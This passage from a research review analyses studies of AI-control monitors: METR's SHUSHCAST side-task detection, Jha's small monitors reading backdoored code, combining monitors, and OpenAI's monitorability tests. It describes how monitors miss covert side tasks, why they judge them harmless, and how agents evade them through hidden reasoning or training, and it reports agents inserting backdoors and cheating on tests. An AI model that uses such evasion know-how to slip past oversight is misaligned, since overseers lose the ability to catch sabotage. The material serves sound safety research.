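Given the other two trends, though, the correlation was almost bound to appear. A stronger agent raises both the ratio and the percent uncaught, and so does a weaker monitor. As in the MIT team's Debate game, the ratio would correlate with the outcome even if only one of the two models mattered. Suppose, in an invented example, that three models with horizons of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours each monitor all three as agents. The weakest monitor misses 60% of side tasks, the middle one 40% and the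 strongest 20%, whichever agent they watch. Sorted by ratio, the nine pairs look like this:

| Agent's horizon ÷ monitor's horizon | Number of pairs | Average percent uncaught | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1 | 20% | – |
| 1/4 | 2 | 30% | 20–40% |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 20–60% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 16 | 1 | 60% | – |

The averages rise steadily with the ratio, even though the agent's strength makes no difference. The last column shows this, because pairs with the same ratio have very different results. A developer who used the 40% average for a ratio of 1 would be wrong by 20 percentage points for two of the three pairs.

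In SHUSHCAST the agent does seem to matter, but the same check applies. METR's plot of pairs with similar horizons provides that check for a ratio of about 1, but METR draws no conclusion from the plot. These pairs are also harder to interpret because a model's closest match is itself, and a model may be unusually good or bad at reading its own work.

The correlation also deserves caution because pairs at both ends of the range strengthen it. The highest ratios come from pairing the strongest agents with monitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes fail to follow a transcript. No company would choose such a pair. At the lowest ratios, strong monitors watch old agents that announce what they are doing, so detection takes no skill. A developer deciding whether last year's model can monitor this year's needs to know how steep the relationship is between these extremes.

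METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents relative strength as evidence that can inform which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply developers can implement them. For now, the evidence suggests that the monitor with the longer horizon will probably catch more, but it doesn't support a rule such as "a ratio of 4 is safe". METR's tasks for measuring horizons are also nearly saturated, which makes the ratio hard to calculate for the newest agents.

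### Noticing a side task and judging it harmless

METR also read the transcripts and the monitors' written reviews to see why monitors failed. The weakest monitors sometimes missed the side task entirely. GPT-4 Turbo reviewed a run in which the agent downloaded and ran the tool that searches for security weaknesses, concluded that the agent had worked only on its assignment, and gave a probability of 0. GPT-4o, a somewhat stronger monitor, missed an unrelated mathematical problem in the middle of the machine learning exercise and also gave 0. Slightly stronger monitors tended to miss things on longer main tasks, which have longer transcripts.

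Most monitors, however, described the agent's actions well, including those unrelated to its assignment. They often failed because they didn't find those actions suspicious enough. In another run, GPT-4o noticed the same security tool and reasoned that the agent might be using it to extract the secret from the small language model. The agent is supposed to get the secret by talking to the model, so a monitor that understood the puzzle well would have had less reason to accept that explanation.

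GPT-5 did far better on the conspicuous side tasks. It caught nearly every successful run involving the security tool or the long mathematical puzzle, and the few it missed scored just below the threshold. Most of its failures were on side tasks that the agent could finish within its hidden reasoning, leaving only a short answer to write down. METR doubts it is reasonable to expect any monitor to catch these.

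But GPT-5 also failed to flag some behavior that METR thinks a person would have questioned. In one run, the agent kept returning to a phrase that had no purpose in its main task. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting described the agent's notes as ordinary record-keeping and rated the run 0.03, below the threshold of 0.12 for that pair.

One can separate the two steps by writing the catch rate as

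$$c = n \times j$$

where *n* is the chance that the monitor notices the side task and *j* is the chance that, having noticed it, the monitor gives it a score above the threshold. Here are three invented monitors:

| Monitor | Notices (*n*) | Judges suspicious (*j*) | Catches (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Middling | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Strong | 95% | 85% | 81% |

The middling monitor catches more than the weak one entirely because it reads better, while the strong monitor catches more than the middling one almost entirely because it has better judgement. A middling monitor that noticed everything would still catch only 50%, whereas with the strong monitor's judgement it would catch about 77%. A plot of catch rate against time horizon would not show this shift from reading to judgement, because both gains would appear as one rising line.

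SHUSHCAST's transcripts suggest that real monitors roughly follow this course. Noticing appears to require only modest ability, which all but the weakest models have. That fits an absolute threshold better than a relative gap. For stronger monitors, time horizon is mainly a proxy for judgement, which has at least two parts.

To distinguish necessary steps from unnecessary ones, a monitor must be able to work out what the assignment requires. This ability should rise with the monitor's time horizon, but SHUSHCAST probably makes the link look closer than it usually is, because its main tasks come from the same collection METR uses to measure horizons. A monitor with a long horizon is therefore, almost by definition, better at the tasks whose transcripts it reads. The horizon could be a poorer guide for a developer whose agents do quite different work.

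The monitor also needs to be suspicious enough of the agent, which may depend on its training and instructions as much as on its capability. GPT-4o interpreted the security tool charitably, much as weak judges in debates accept claims too easily. METR instructs the monitor to disregard whatever the assignment would normally involve, but the monitor has to decide which actions that covers. If different instructions could make a monitor less forgiving without causing more false alarms, they could reduce the effect of the capability gap without a stronger monitor.

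General leniency alone can't explain these misses, because the separate threshold for each pair corrects for it. Misjudgement hurts detection when the monitor rates the side task as no stranger than the oddities of innocent runs. If a run with a side task scores exactly 0, no threshold can separate it from an innocent run that also scored 0.

### Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning

The catch rate for GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could read its reasoning as well as its actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose only from 72% to 78%. METR calculated each figure by averaging the monitors' individual catch rates on successful side tasks.

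METR first reported these figures for GPT-5 as 39% and 92%, changed them to 30% and 88% about a week later, and corrected them to 52% and 80% in July 2026. The corrected benefit is 28 points, about half of what the post originally reported, but the post's opening summary still has the old figure of more than 50 points.

Even so, monitors that read GPT-5's reasoning missed 20% of its successful side tasks, down from 48% when they saw only its actions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share missed fell from 28% to 22%. METR offers two explanations for the smaller drop. Monitors saw GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and a summary may leave out the sentence that reveals the side task. Monitors also caught Claude so often from its actions alone that there was less room for improvement.

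A third explanation is that some side tasks leave almost no evidence in the agent's actions. When an agent can count a list in its head and write down a number, the evidence is in its reasoning. On such tasks the benefit comes from access to that reasoning, and a stronger monitor without access would gain little. METR wants to separate these cases in future by testing two abilities. One is getting away with actions that leave a visible result, which a perfect monitor could in principle always detect. The other is computing something silently, which may leave no trace. Until then, a long-horizon agent's success in SHUSHCAST partly reflects how much it can do before it uses a tool.

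The GPT-5 comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of visible reasoning. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI models monitored the GPT-5 transcripts from the service with visible reasoning. If METR averaged the 52% over a wider pool of monitors, some of the 28 points would come from the difference in monitors. Visible reasoning also makes transcripts longer, and METR left out those that a monitor couldn't process. METR suspects that long runs are harder to monitor, so leaving them out may make visible reasoning look somewhat more useful than it is.

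Earlier work by METR nevertheless points in the same direction. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (METR, 2025) repeated a Google DeepMind test of monitors that read an agent's reasoning, using Claude models and GPT-4o as the agents. These agents couldn't evade even weaker monitors without losing much of their accuracy on the task. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, reached an average AUROC of 0.822 against the most evasive agents, which isn't directly comparable with SHUSHCAST's catch rates at 5% false positives. According to METR, monitors with access to the reasoning were so effective on such problems largely because the model nearly always stated its plan for evading the monitor in that reasoning. A weak monitor can recognise a plan written out in plain words.

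The capability gap would then matter less when the reasoning is visible. SHUSHCAST can't yet confirm this, because METR has fewer runs with visible reasoning and says the relationship with the time-horizon ratio is more complicated in those runs. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

### Transcripts too long for weak monitors

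Some transcripts exceeded a monitor's context length, the most text a model can take in at once. METR treated these runs as if the monitor had given a probability of 0. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, and less than 4% for every other monitor.

The rule makes weak monitors look worse at detection than they are. If GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 40% of the side tasks that it could read, and 23% of the transcripts were too long, its measured catch rate would be about 31%. The nine-point drop would look like an effect of the capability gap, even though it is unrelated to the monitor's ability to recognise a side task. The drop is slightly offset if innocent transcripts are too long equally often. These also score 0, so when METR allows false positives on 5% of all innocent runs, the monitor can flag about 6.5% of those it read, which lets it catch slightly more side tasks.

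Most of the overlong transcripts came from agents with visible reasoning. METR emphasises a correlation between the ratio and the percent uncaught that excludes those agents, so it is less affected by this error. For agents with visible reasoning, METR warns that the trend could change significantly once monitors can read long transcripts in pieces. When METR kept only runs that every monitor could process, agents were easier for all monitors to catch when their reasoning was visible. This restriction avoids penalising monitors for short context lengths, but it biases the sample towards short runs.

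### A threshold from a handful of runs

The 5% threshold is another source of error, since only about six of 120 innocent runs lie above it. If those runs were independent, the monitor's true false positive rate could easily be between 2% and 9%. One pair might look better than another only because its threshold came out lower.

The runs aren't independent, because they come from only six main tasks. With 20 runs per task, a single task that gets high suspicion scores could supply all six of the highest innocent scores and so set the threshold for every side task. The secret-extraction puzzle could plausibly do this, because coaxing a secret out of a language model looks like misbehaviour, and half of the main tasks are versions of the puzzle. If it did raise the threshold, the monitor would miss side tasks during a Wikipedia lookup that it could easily have caught with a lower one.

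METR estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its runs and recalculating the threshold each time. This accounts for chance variation in the runs but not for the choice of side tasks, and a different set of nine might have given different results even with unlimited runs. Errors in individual thresholds should partly cancel out across many pairs, so the broad trends are more reliable than the figure for any one pair.

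METR also could not determine whether longer main tasks make hidden side tasks harder to detect, or whether longer side tasks make them easier to detect. It found only noisy trends in either direction, which it attributes to its small, uniform set of tasks and to agents whose strategies were too simple to depend on task length. In separate question-answering tests, monitors with access to the agent's reasoning were better at detecting hidden work when it took many words or when the agent was less likely to succeed at it. If that holds for agents with tools, a stronger agent could be harder to catch because more side tasks are easy for it.

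### Agents that nobody trained to hide

METR put little effort into getting the best performance from the agents or the monitors. It did not optimise the agents for handling two tasks at once, and thinks that doing so could improve them substantially and perhaps change the trends. It could also have prompted the monitors better. These two improvements would move the catch rate in opposite directions, and it is unclear which would have the larger effect.

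METR reports a result that gives some reason to worry more about the agents. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to fool a monitor based on GPT-4o after training directly against it. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters, which would make the monitor roughly 25 times larger than the model that fooled it. A forecast based only on time horizons would not account for this kind of change, because training an agent to evade a monitor need not make it better at long software tasks.

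SHUSHCAST therefore supports a forecast only for agents much like the ones METR tested, which were told to be discreet but had little practice at it. METR's *Notes* and *Updates*, which list its smaller publications, run to November 2026 and contain no second round of results. METR staff have since examined monitoring systems used at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities in both. In September 2026, Haskins and colleagues at METR described a monitor that checks individual actions and can block them, and set out the claims that would have to be true for it to work.

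## Twenty-four small monitors reading code backdoored by stronger models

In METR's study, the monitors differed in how much text they could take in as well as in skill, and most of the side tasks were harmless. Jha's study, a single-author preprint from August 2026, avoids both problems by using short programs with real backdoors. Twenty-four monitors of very different skill read the same code, so the results show how detection varies when only the monitor changes.

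The code comes from a public dataset built on APPS, the same programming exercises used in MIT's Backdoor Code game. The main test has 1,375 Python solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, wrote backdoors into 172 of them, and the other 1,203 have none. A monitor therefore can't do well by flagging everything, as it could in the MIT game. Jha removed all comments from the code because many of them identified the backdoor.

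The monitors are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they range from 0.36 billion to 32 billion parameters. They come from nine lineages, including Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. Models in a lineage share the same original training.

### Scoring by the odds of yes against no

Jha doesn't wait for a monitor to write its answer. The suspicion score is the difference between its internal weights for YES and NO, called logits, which the model would convert into probabilities before choosing a word:

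$$s = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO}) = \ln\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{NO})}$$

Suppose a monitor gives YES a probability of 10% and NO 90% for one program, and 0.1% and 99.9% for another. It would probably answer "no" both times, but the scores are −2.2 and −6.9, so the first program ranks as more suspicious. A monitor that never answers "yes" can therefore still rank every backdoored program above every clean one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a written verdict would lose this information, because it reduces the probability to a single bit and leaves many samples tied.

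The score also separates a monitor's skill from its strictness, which verdicts alone don't. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models as monitors of misbehaviour and found that, for most of them, fewer misses came with more false alarms.

It also avoids weak models' trouble with answer formats. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had 16 small models judge whether solutions to problems were correct. When there was room for only a very short answer, a model with 1 billion parameters gave no readable verdict in about 6% of cases, while models with 3 billion or more failed less than 0.1% of the time. Researchers have to give such cases a default score. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Its monitors were frontier models, but if weak monitors often needed the default, their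 results would partly measure how well they follow instructions.

Other evidence on how much the method helps is mixed. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked small Qwen3 models whether answers met given criteria. On general questions, using the odds instead of the written verdict raised accuracy from 37% to 58% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), but only from 89% to 91% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On science questions, the smallest models barely improved, while the larger ones improved a lot.

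Xie and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. On the science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.835 with the classifier, up from 0.449 with the odds. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result suggests that small models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. A developer might therefore get better detection from a weak monitor than Jha's scores indicate.

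Jha's monitors also answer without reasoning first. Apollo Research found that reasoning clearly improves small monitors and makes little difference to most frontier ones, so the lack of reasoning may be another reason the weak monitors do so badly.

### Skill and size

The monitors' pAUCs range from 0.028, which is worse than chance, to 0.803. A reviewer using the best monitor, Qwen3.6-27B, would catch 80% of the backdoors on average while flagging at most 10% of the honest programs.

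Most of the monitors are near the bottom of this range. Fourteen did better than chance on a separate set of samples but scored only 0.036 to 0.193 in the main test. Only four appear clearly stronger, and the table lists them with two weaker models.

| Monitor | Parameters | pAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 0.803 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, cut down for coding | 35 billion before the cut | 0.455 |
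| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 24 billion | 0.407 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 32 billion | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary prompt | 8 billion | 0.149 |

Jha checked that the two best monitors were not relying on an accidental feature of the data. Program length predicted backdoors no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). All 20 programs that Gemma-4-26B rated most suspicious had backdoors, as did 17 of the 20 that Qwen3.6-27B rated most suspicious.

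Size still matters, despite OLMo-2-32B's low score. Jha's original pool stopped at 13 billion parameters, and its best monitor scored only 0.23. All four strong monitors are larger than that. Only fairly large monitors did well here, though being large did not guarantee a good score. Parameter count can also mislead, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The cut-down Qwen model uses about 3 billion for each word it reads, but did much better than OLMo-2-32B, which uses all 32 billion.

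Size is a better guide to accuracy within a family of models than across families. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the accuracy of short verdicts from five Qwen3 models rose steadily with size, from 68% at 0.6 billion parameters to 90% at 14 billion. This pattern did not hold across families, where Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88% and Qwen2.5-7B only 77%. These judges could see the correct answer, which made their task much easier than finding a hidden backdoor. Even so, a gap in parameters is probably more informative when both models belong to the same family.

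Jha treats every monitor as far weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that wrote the backdoors. That is surely right for most of the monitors, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, about a year before the Qwen3.6 models, and a new small model can match an older large one. There may be little or no gap between it and Qwen3.6-27B, which had the study's best score (0.803). If so, that score is weak evidence that a monitor can catch a much stronger model. The low scores of the older and smaller monitors are better evidence about wide gaps.

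### Six prompts for one monitor

The prompt's wording also affects detection. Jha gave Qwen3-8B six different prompts for the same backdoors, so the capability gap stayed constant, but its pAUC ranged from 0.069, barely better than guessing, to 0.228. The best prompt scored 3.3 times as high as the worst, while the best of the 14 weak monitors scored 5.4 times as high as the worst. A developer limited to weak monitors could therefore gain a lot by rewriting the prompt, though not as much as by changing the model.

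Stronger monitors seem less sensitive to prompt changes. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) started from a prompt of about 281 lines and removed one component at a time. Averaged over three monitors, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, seven of the eight cuts changed the ranking of transcripts by less than the margin of error. The exception was removing the instruction to write out the reasoning step by step. Removing the scoring guide made the scores less accurate but left the ranking almost unchanged, and pAUC depends only on ranking.

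Storf and colleagues compared 15 prompts on three frontier models and similarly found that picking the best one usually worked as well as refining a prompt at length, and sometimes better, because the refined prompts fitted quirks of the training data.

The comparison with Qwen3-8B is loose because Apollo Research trimmed a prompt that already worked well, whereas some of Jha's six prompts hardly worked. If weak monitors are more sensitive to prompt wording, though, an experiment that gives every monitor the same prompt may exaggerate the benefit of a stronger monitor. A strong monitor will work adequately with a mediocre prompt, while a weak one may score near chance until somebody finds wording that suits it.

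### Backdoors by other authors

For a second test, Jha used 767 backdoored programs written by six models: o3-mini, o1-mini, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet set is separate from the one in the main test. All six sets share the same 600 honest programs, so any difference in a monitor's performance between sets must come from the backdoored programs.

Jha ranked the monitors by their skill in the main test and by their average skill across the six sets. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. A monitor that is good at finding one model's backdoors is usually good at finding other models' backdoors too.

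This supports the MIT study's simplification of giving each overseer a single score for all attackers. But because Jha averaged over the six sets, a monitor that does poorly on one author's code could still keep its rank. The pool's wide range also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Qwen3.6-27B is easy to tell from a monitor that scores at chance, but it is much less certain to stay ahead of Gemma-4-26B, which scored only 0.022 lower.

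Detection can also get worse as the model writing the backdoors gets stronger, even if the monitors' ranking stays the same. Suppose three monitors have pAUCs of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 on a weak model's backdoors, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 on a stronger model's. The ranking is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but each monitor catches half as much.

Testing for such a fall would require each monitor's pAUC or catch rate for each of the six authors, which the preprint doesn't report. It does include one indirect comparison. The monitor that Jha selected as best on separate samples scored 0.733 on the second test, while the two strongest monitors scored 0.781 and 0.803 on the main one. Most of the models in the second test are older or smaller than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if a wider gap hurts detection, scores should have been lower on the main test. They were higher, but the tests also use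 different problems and different honest programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the gap.

Even a full set of figures would need careful reading. The six sets average about 128 backdoored programs, so catching one more changes a monitor's pAUC by around 0.008 in a set of that size. GPT-4's set has only 57. Because the dataset keeps only backdoors that work, a weak model's set may also lean towards easy problems. Comparing only problems that several models all backdoored successfully would avoid this, and would be a good check on the MIT team's finding that stronger models' working backdoors were no more likely to fool a given monitor.

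### Combining monitors

Averaging the scores of weak monitors might make up for their lack of skill if they miss different things. *Ensemble monitoring for AI control* (2026) by Koran and colleagues, which released Jha's dataset, supports this idea. According to Jha, they built twelve monitors from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompt and the fine-tuning. About 95% of diverse groups of five did better than one call to the larger GPT-4.1, at roughly the same cost. Combining monitors helped most with the weakest base model, raising the pAUC from 0.162 to 0.553. The groups of five did not consistently beat GPT-5.1, which scored 0.783 alone.

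Jha found that groups did worse on average than their best member. The two findings sound contradictory, but they compare the groups with different things. Jha's results for Qwen3-8B show how much this matters:

| Qwen3-8B with | pAUC |
|---|---|
| The ordinary prompt | 0.149 |
| The best of the six prompts | 0.228 |
| The best combination of prompts | 0.226 |

Koran and colleagues compare a group with one fixed monitor, and by that measure the combination improves on the ordinary prompt by 52%. Jha compares a group with its own best member, which the same combination trails by 0.002. Both comparisons are reasonable. The first is useful to a developer who can afford five calls to a cheap model but not a better model, but a developer who already knows which monitor is best gains nothing by adding others.

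The developer often doesn't know which model is best and has to choose on limited data. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined this with 30 language models that answered multiple-choice questions. A majority vote among three models beat the most accurate of them in about 10% of all possible groups. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best model in each group and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote won in about 19% of groups. Voting is therefore more attractive when the developer is unsure which model is best, but it still usually loses.

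Jha ran a similar check, choosing monitors on one set of data and testing them on the six authors' backdoors. The best single monitor scored 0.733, while the best-looking groups of three and four scored 0.723 and 0.676, respectively.

Jha also found that groups fall further behind their best member as their average skill rises. The least skilled quarter of pairs trailed their better member by an average of 0.013, and the most skilled quarter by 0.175. He concludes that combining monitors helps less as they improve, but notes that part of the trend is mechanical, since a skilled group usually has a strong member that is hard to beat.

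The make-up of the pool probably explains much of the rest. Twenty-four monitors form 276 pairs. If only four monitors are strong, six pairs combine two strong monitors and 80 combine a strong one with a weak one. The top quarter has 69 pairs, so at least 63 of them must include a weak monitor. In such a pair, averaging mainly dilutes the better score. The loss of 0.175 is therefore evidence against pairing a good monitor with a bad one, but much weaker evidence about pairing two good ones. The best pair scored 0.808, which is 0.005 above Qwen3.6-27B alone, and Jha treats the difference as noise because he picked the pair on the test data.

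Apollo Research's work with frontier monitors is more encouraging, though adding monitors again improved the ranking only slightly. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference severity ratings. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo Research chose these groups on the same data, so these gains are upper bounds. The reference ratings also come from several models working together, which may favour averages over single judges.

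Some models rate everything too severely and others too leniently, and averaging their scores also partly cancels out these biases. This helps a company that sends every transcript above a fixed score to a reviewer, though pAUC doesn't capture the benefit.

### Shared detection and individual error

Koran and colleagues favoured groups whose members' scores had a low average correlation on backdoored programs, which seems sensible because a second monitor that always agrees with the first adds nothing. In Jha's data, however, the correlation between two monitors is almost unrelated to how well the pair performs relative to its better member (rank correlation 0.05).

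To find out why, Jha treats a monitor's score for a backdoored program as the sum of two parts:

$$s_m(i) = \lambda_m\, d(i) + e_m(i)$$

Here *d*(*i*) is how easy the backdoor in program *i* is to detect in general, λ<sub>*m*</sub> is how closely monitor *m* tracks this, and *e*<sub>*m*</sub>(*i*) is the monitor's individual error. Jha estimates *d* from the average score of all the monitors outside the pair. If one puts scores and *d* on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated to *d*, the agreement between two monitors is

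$$\text{corr}(s_m, s_n) = \lambda_m \lambda_n + \text{cov}(e_m, e_n)$$

Two monitors can thus agree because they detect the same backdoors or because they make the same mistakes. In an invented example, two good monitors each have λ = 0.8 and unrelated errors, so their agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two bad monitors with λ = 0.2 whose errors have a covariance of 0.60 have the same agreement, 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.60 = 0.64. If the bad monitors' errors were unrelated, their agreement would be just 0.04, and they would look diverse only because each makes its own mistakes.

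Jha's pool contains many monitors of this last kind. The part of agreement that comes from shared detections rises with the pair's skill, while the part that comes from errors shows no trend. Better monitors therefore agree more with the rest of the pool (the rank correlation between skill and agreement is 0.84). When Jha selected groups of three purely for low agreement, their pAUC on new data fell to 0.068, because the monitors selected this way can hardly detect anything.

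A group's gain over its best member tends to be smaller when its monitors have more shared detection (−0.25) and larger when they have more shared error (+0.26). These relationships cancel out, so the total of shared detection and shared error barely predicts the gain. The same cancellation appeared in seven of Jha's eight evaluations, but these overlap and are not independent confirmations.

The link between shared errors and a better result is odd, and Kim found the reverse after controlling for model accuracy. Jha offers no causal explanation and says that the figure mixes several effects, probably including redundancy. Most groups in this pool lose something by averaging, but two nearly identical monitors lose almost nothing, because their average is much the same as either one. Their near-zero gain is therefore high for this pool, and choosing monitors because they share errors would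 be a mistake. Jha also tried selecting for low shared error alone, but this didn't beat choosing by skill either.

The method works only if the average of the other monitors reflects real detectability, so some of them have to be competent. When Jha estimated *d* from only the weaker half of the pool, the relationship between skill and shared detection reversed.

### Monitors and model families

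In Jha's tests, pairing monitors from different lineages didn't help, though it is the obvious way to get different errors. With one monitor fixed and its partners matched for skill, a partner from another lineage gave a pAUC 0.008 lower than one from the same lineage, a difference well within chance. Monitors from the same lineage agreed slightly more than monitors from different lineages, but this too could be chance.

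An earlier version of the analysis, with 22 monitors, found a larger and statistically significant difference in agreement. That result did not hold when Jha added two more monitors, mainly because one of them was a competent monitor from a lineage that had previously had only weak ones. The apparent effect of lineage was partly an effect of skill. Any claim about the diversity of monitors therefore depends on which monitors the researchers included.

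Other studies disagree about how much families matter. Apollo Research found that rating errors were closely correlated among Claude models and among GPT models, but found no such pattern among Gemini models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the effect of family among models used as judges varied by dataset. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven families did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Combining monitors from different developers may remove some shared bias, but a skilled monitor is still needed.

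A separate problem arises when a company trains or calibrates a monitor on one model's sabotage and then uses it on a model from another family. Pinto addresses this in *Calibration-family overfit* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "why trusted sabotage monitors don't transfer across lineages". According to Jha, Pinto varied the family of the model that a trained monitor watched and found that the family made a difference.

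This is compatible with the stable order in Jha's second test. His monitors were not trained on any model's backdoors, so they could not have specialised in one model's style. A trained monitor may learn the style of one model family and miss the same kind of sabotage in a different style. It could then stop outperforming an untrained monitor when the company switches models, even though the capability gap has hardly changed.

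Thresholds can also fail to transfer from one model to the next. The pAUC measures the ranking within a test, and Jha's six sets all use the same honest programs. In practice, the honest code would come from the new model too. If that model writes in a more unusual style, a threshold set on its predecessor's code could produce far more false alarms. Jha's data cannot show how common this is.

### One task and no frontier monitors

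All of Jha's results come from short solutions to competition problems, where the monitor reads a complete program at once and answers one clear question. A deliberate backdoor in a small program is harder to explain as innocent than the side tasks that METR's monitors noticed but judged harmless, so the monitors that do best on code may not do best on agents.

Jha tested no monitor larger than 32 billion parameters, and says that the models companies use as trusted monitors are stronger than any in his pool. His warning about combining monitors is therefore least certain for the strongest ones. It is also unclear whether those monitors would differ as much in skill as the ones he tested. Storf and colleagues found that three frontier models performed about equally well as monitors of agents across a variety of simple prompts. If frontier monitors generally perform this similarly, replacing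 one with another may do little to improve detection, even if one is clearly more capable overall.

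## OpenAI's test of weak monitors given more thinking time

Jha's monitors had to answer without reasoning first, and most did badly. A developer who can't use a stronger monitor might be able to improve a weak one by letting it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). They varied the monitor, how long it reasons and whether it can read the monitored model's chain of thought. They also varied the monitored model's size and thinking time.

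OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of another model's behaviour. The property may be a form of misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as reliance on a hint. The test suite contains 13 evaluations across 24 environments.

### Three ways to establish the right answer

Scoring a monitor requires knowing what it should have found. This was easy to establish in METR's test because the researchers had assigned the side tasks themselves. Much of OpenAI's suite concerns why a model gave an answer, which is harder to establish.

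An intervention evaluation changes something in the prompt and checks whether the model's answers change. For example, the researchers add a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a professor favours answer B. If the model then picks B much more often, the hint had an effect, and the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning. Suppose the model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and in 50% with it. At least 30 of every 50 B answers given with the hint are then due to it, but the researchers can't tell which ones, because the model might have picked B anyway in any single run. Guan and colleagues would give the monitor a full score on this question if it reported the hint's influence in at least 60% of those B answers.

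A process evaluation uses a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems. Human experts list these routes, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took. A model that answers correctly must have used one of the routes, but a model that answers incorrectly may have used one too. These evaluations therefore give a catch rate but no false positive rate, as the MIT backdoor game did.

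In an outcome-property evaluation, the researchers can check the property in the model's output. One example is a coding task with tests that no honest solution should be able to pass. If all the tests pass, the model presumably cheated, and the monitor has to recognise this from the model's reasoning or actions. This kind of evaluation is the closest to detecting sabotage. A monitor that spots the use of a professor's hint can follow a line of reasoning, but it may still miss a backdoor.

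The labels in the coding tasks are not fully reliable. Researchers who later reran the tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash found that the model could sometimes meet a supposedly impossible limit on program length with a valid solution. The evaluation counts this as cheating, so it penalizes a monitor that correctly clears the model. When the researchers counted only unambiguous cheating, the same monitor's score on the same transcripts rose by about 17 percentage points.

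### A score that multiplies two rates

For each evaluation, the monitor's score is the product of its catch rate and the share of innocent runs that it correctly clears, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study that borrows the metric, sets out:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR} = c\,(1 - f)$$

Here *c* is the catch rate, also called the true positive rate, and *f* is the false positive rate. The name comes from the geometric mean of the two shares, which is the square root of their product. If a monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the innocent ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Four invented monitors show how the metric behaves:

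| Monitor | Catch rate | False positive rate | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Cautious | 60% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Eager | 90% | 30% | 0.63 |

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, which corrects the main weakness of the MIT win rate. But the metric gives false alarms and missed bad runs equal importance, and a company searching for rare sabotage can't weigh them equally. Among 1,000 innocent runs and 10 bad ones, the eager monitor would raise 300 false alarms and catch 9 bad runs. The cautious monitor would raise 50 false alarms and catch 6, and reviewers would probably prefer it despite its lower score.

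The score also depends on the monitor's threshold for flagging a run as suspicious. For example, a monitor that catches 40% of bad runs with 2% false positives scores 0.39. With a lower threshold, the same monitor might catch 78% with 15% false positives and score 0.66, even though it is no better at ranking bad runs above innocent ones. An improvement in g-mean² can therefore come from a better-placed threshold as well as from better detection. METR's fixed false positive rate and Jha's pAUC rule out the threshold explanation.

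### What extra thinking did for the monitor

In the main comparison, every monitor read the work of GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI varied the monitor and its reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Larger and more capable models generally made better monitors. Monitors that can reason also did better at higher effort, so a developer can improve detection somewhat without replacing the monitor.

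OpenAI's account gives the direction of these trends but doesn't say how much of the difference between weak and strong monitors the extra thinking closed. Any such figure would depend on how long the strong monitor is allowed to think, as these invented scores show:

| Monitor | g-mean² at low effort | g-mean² at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.80 |

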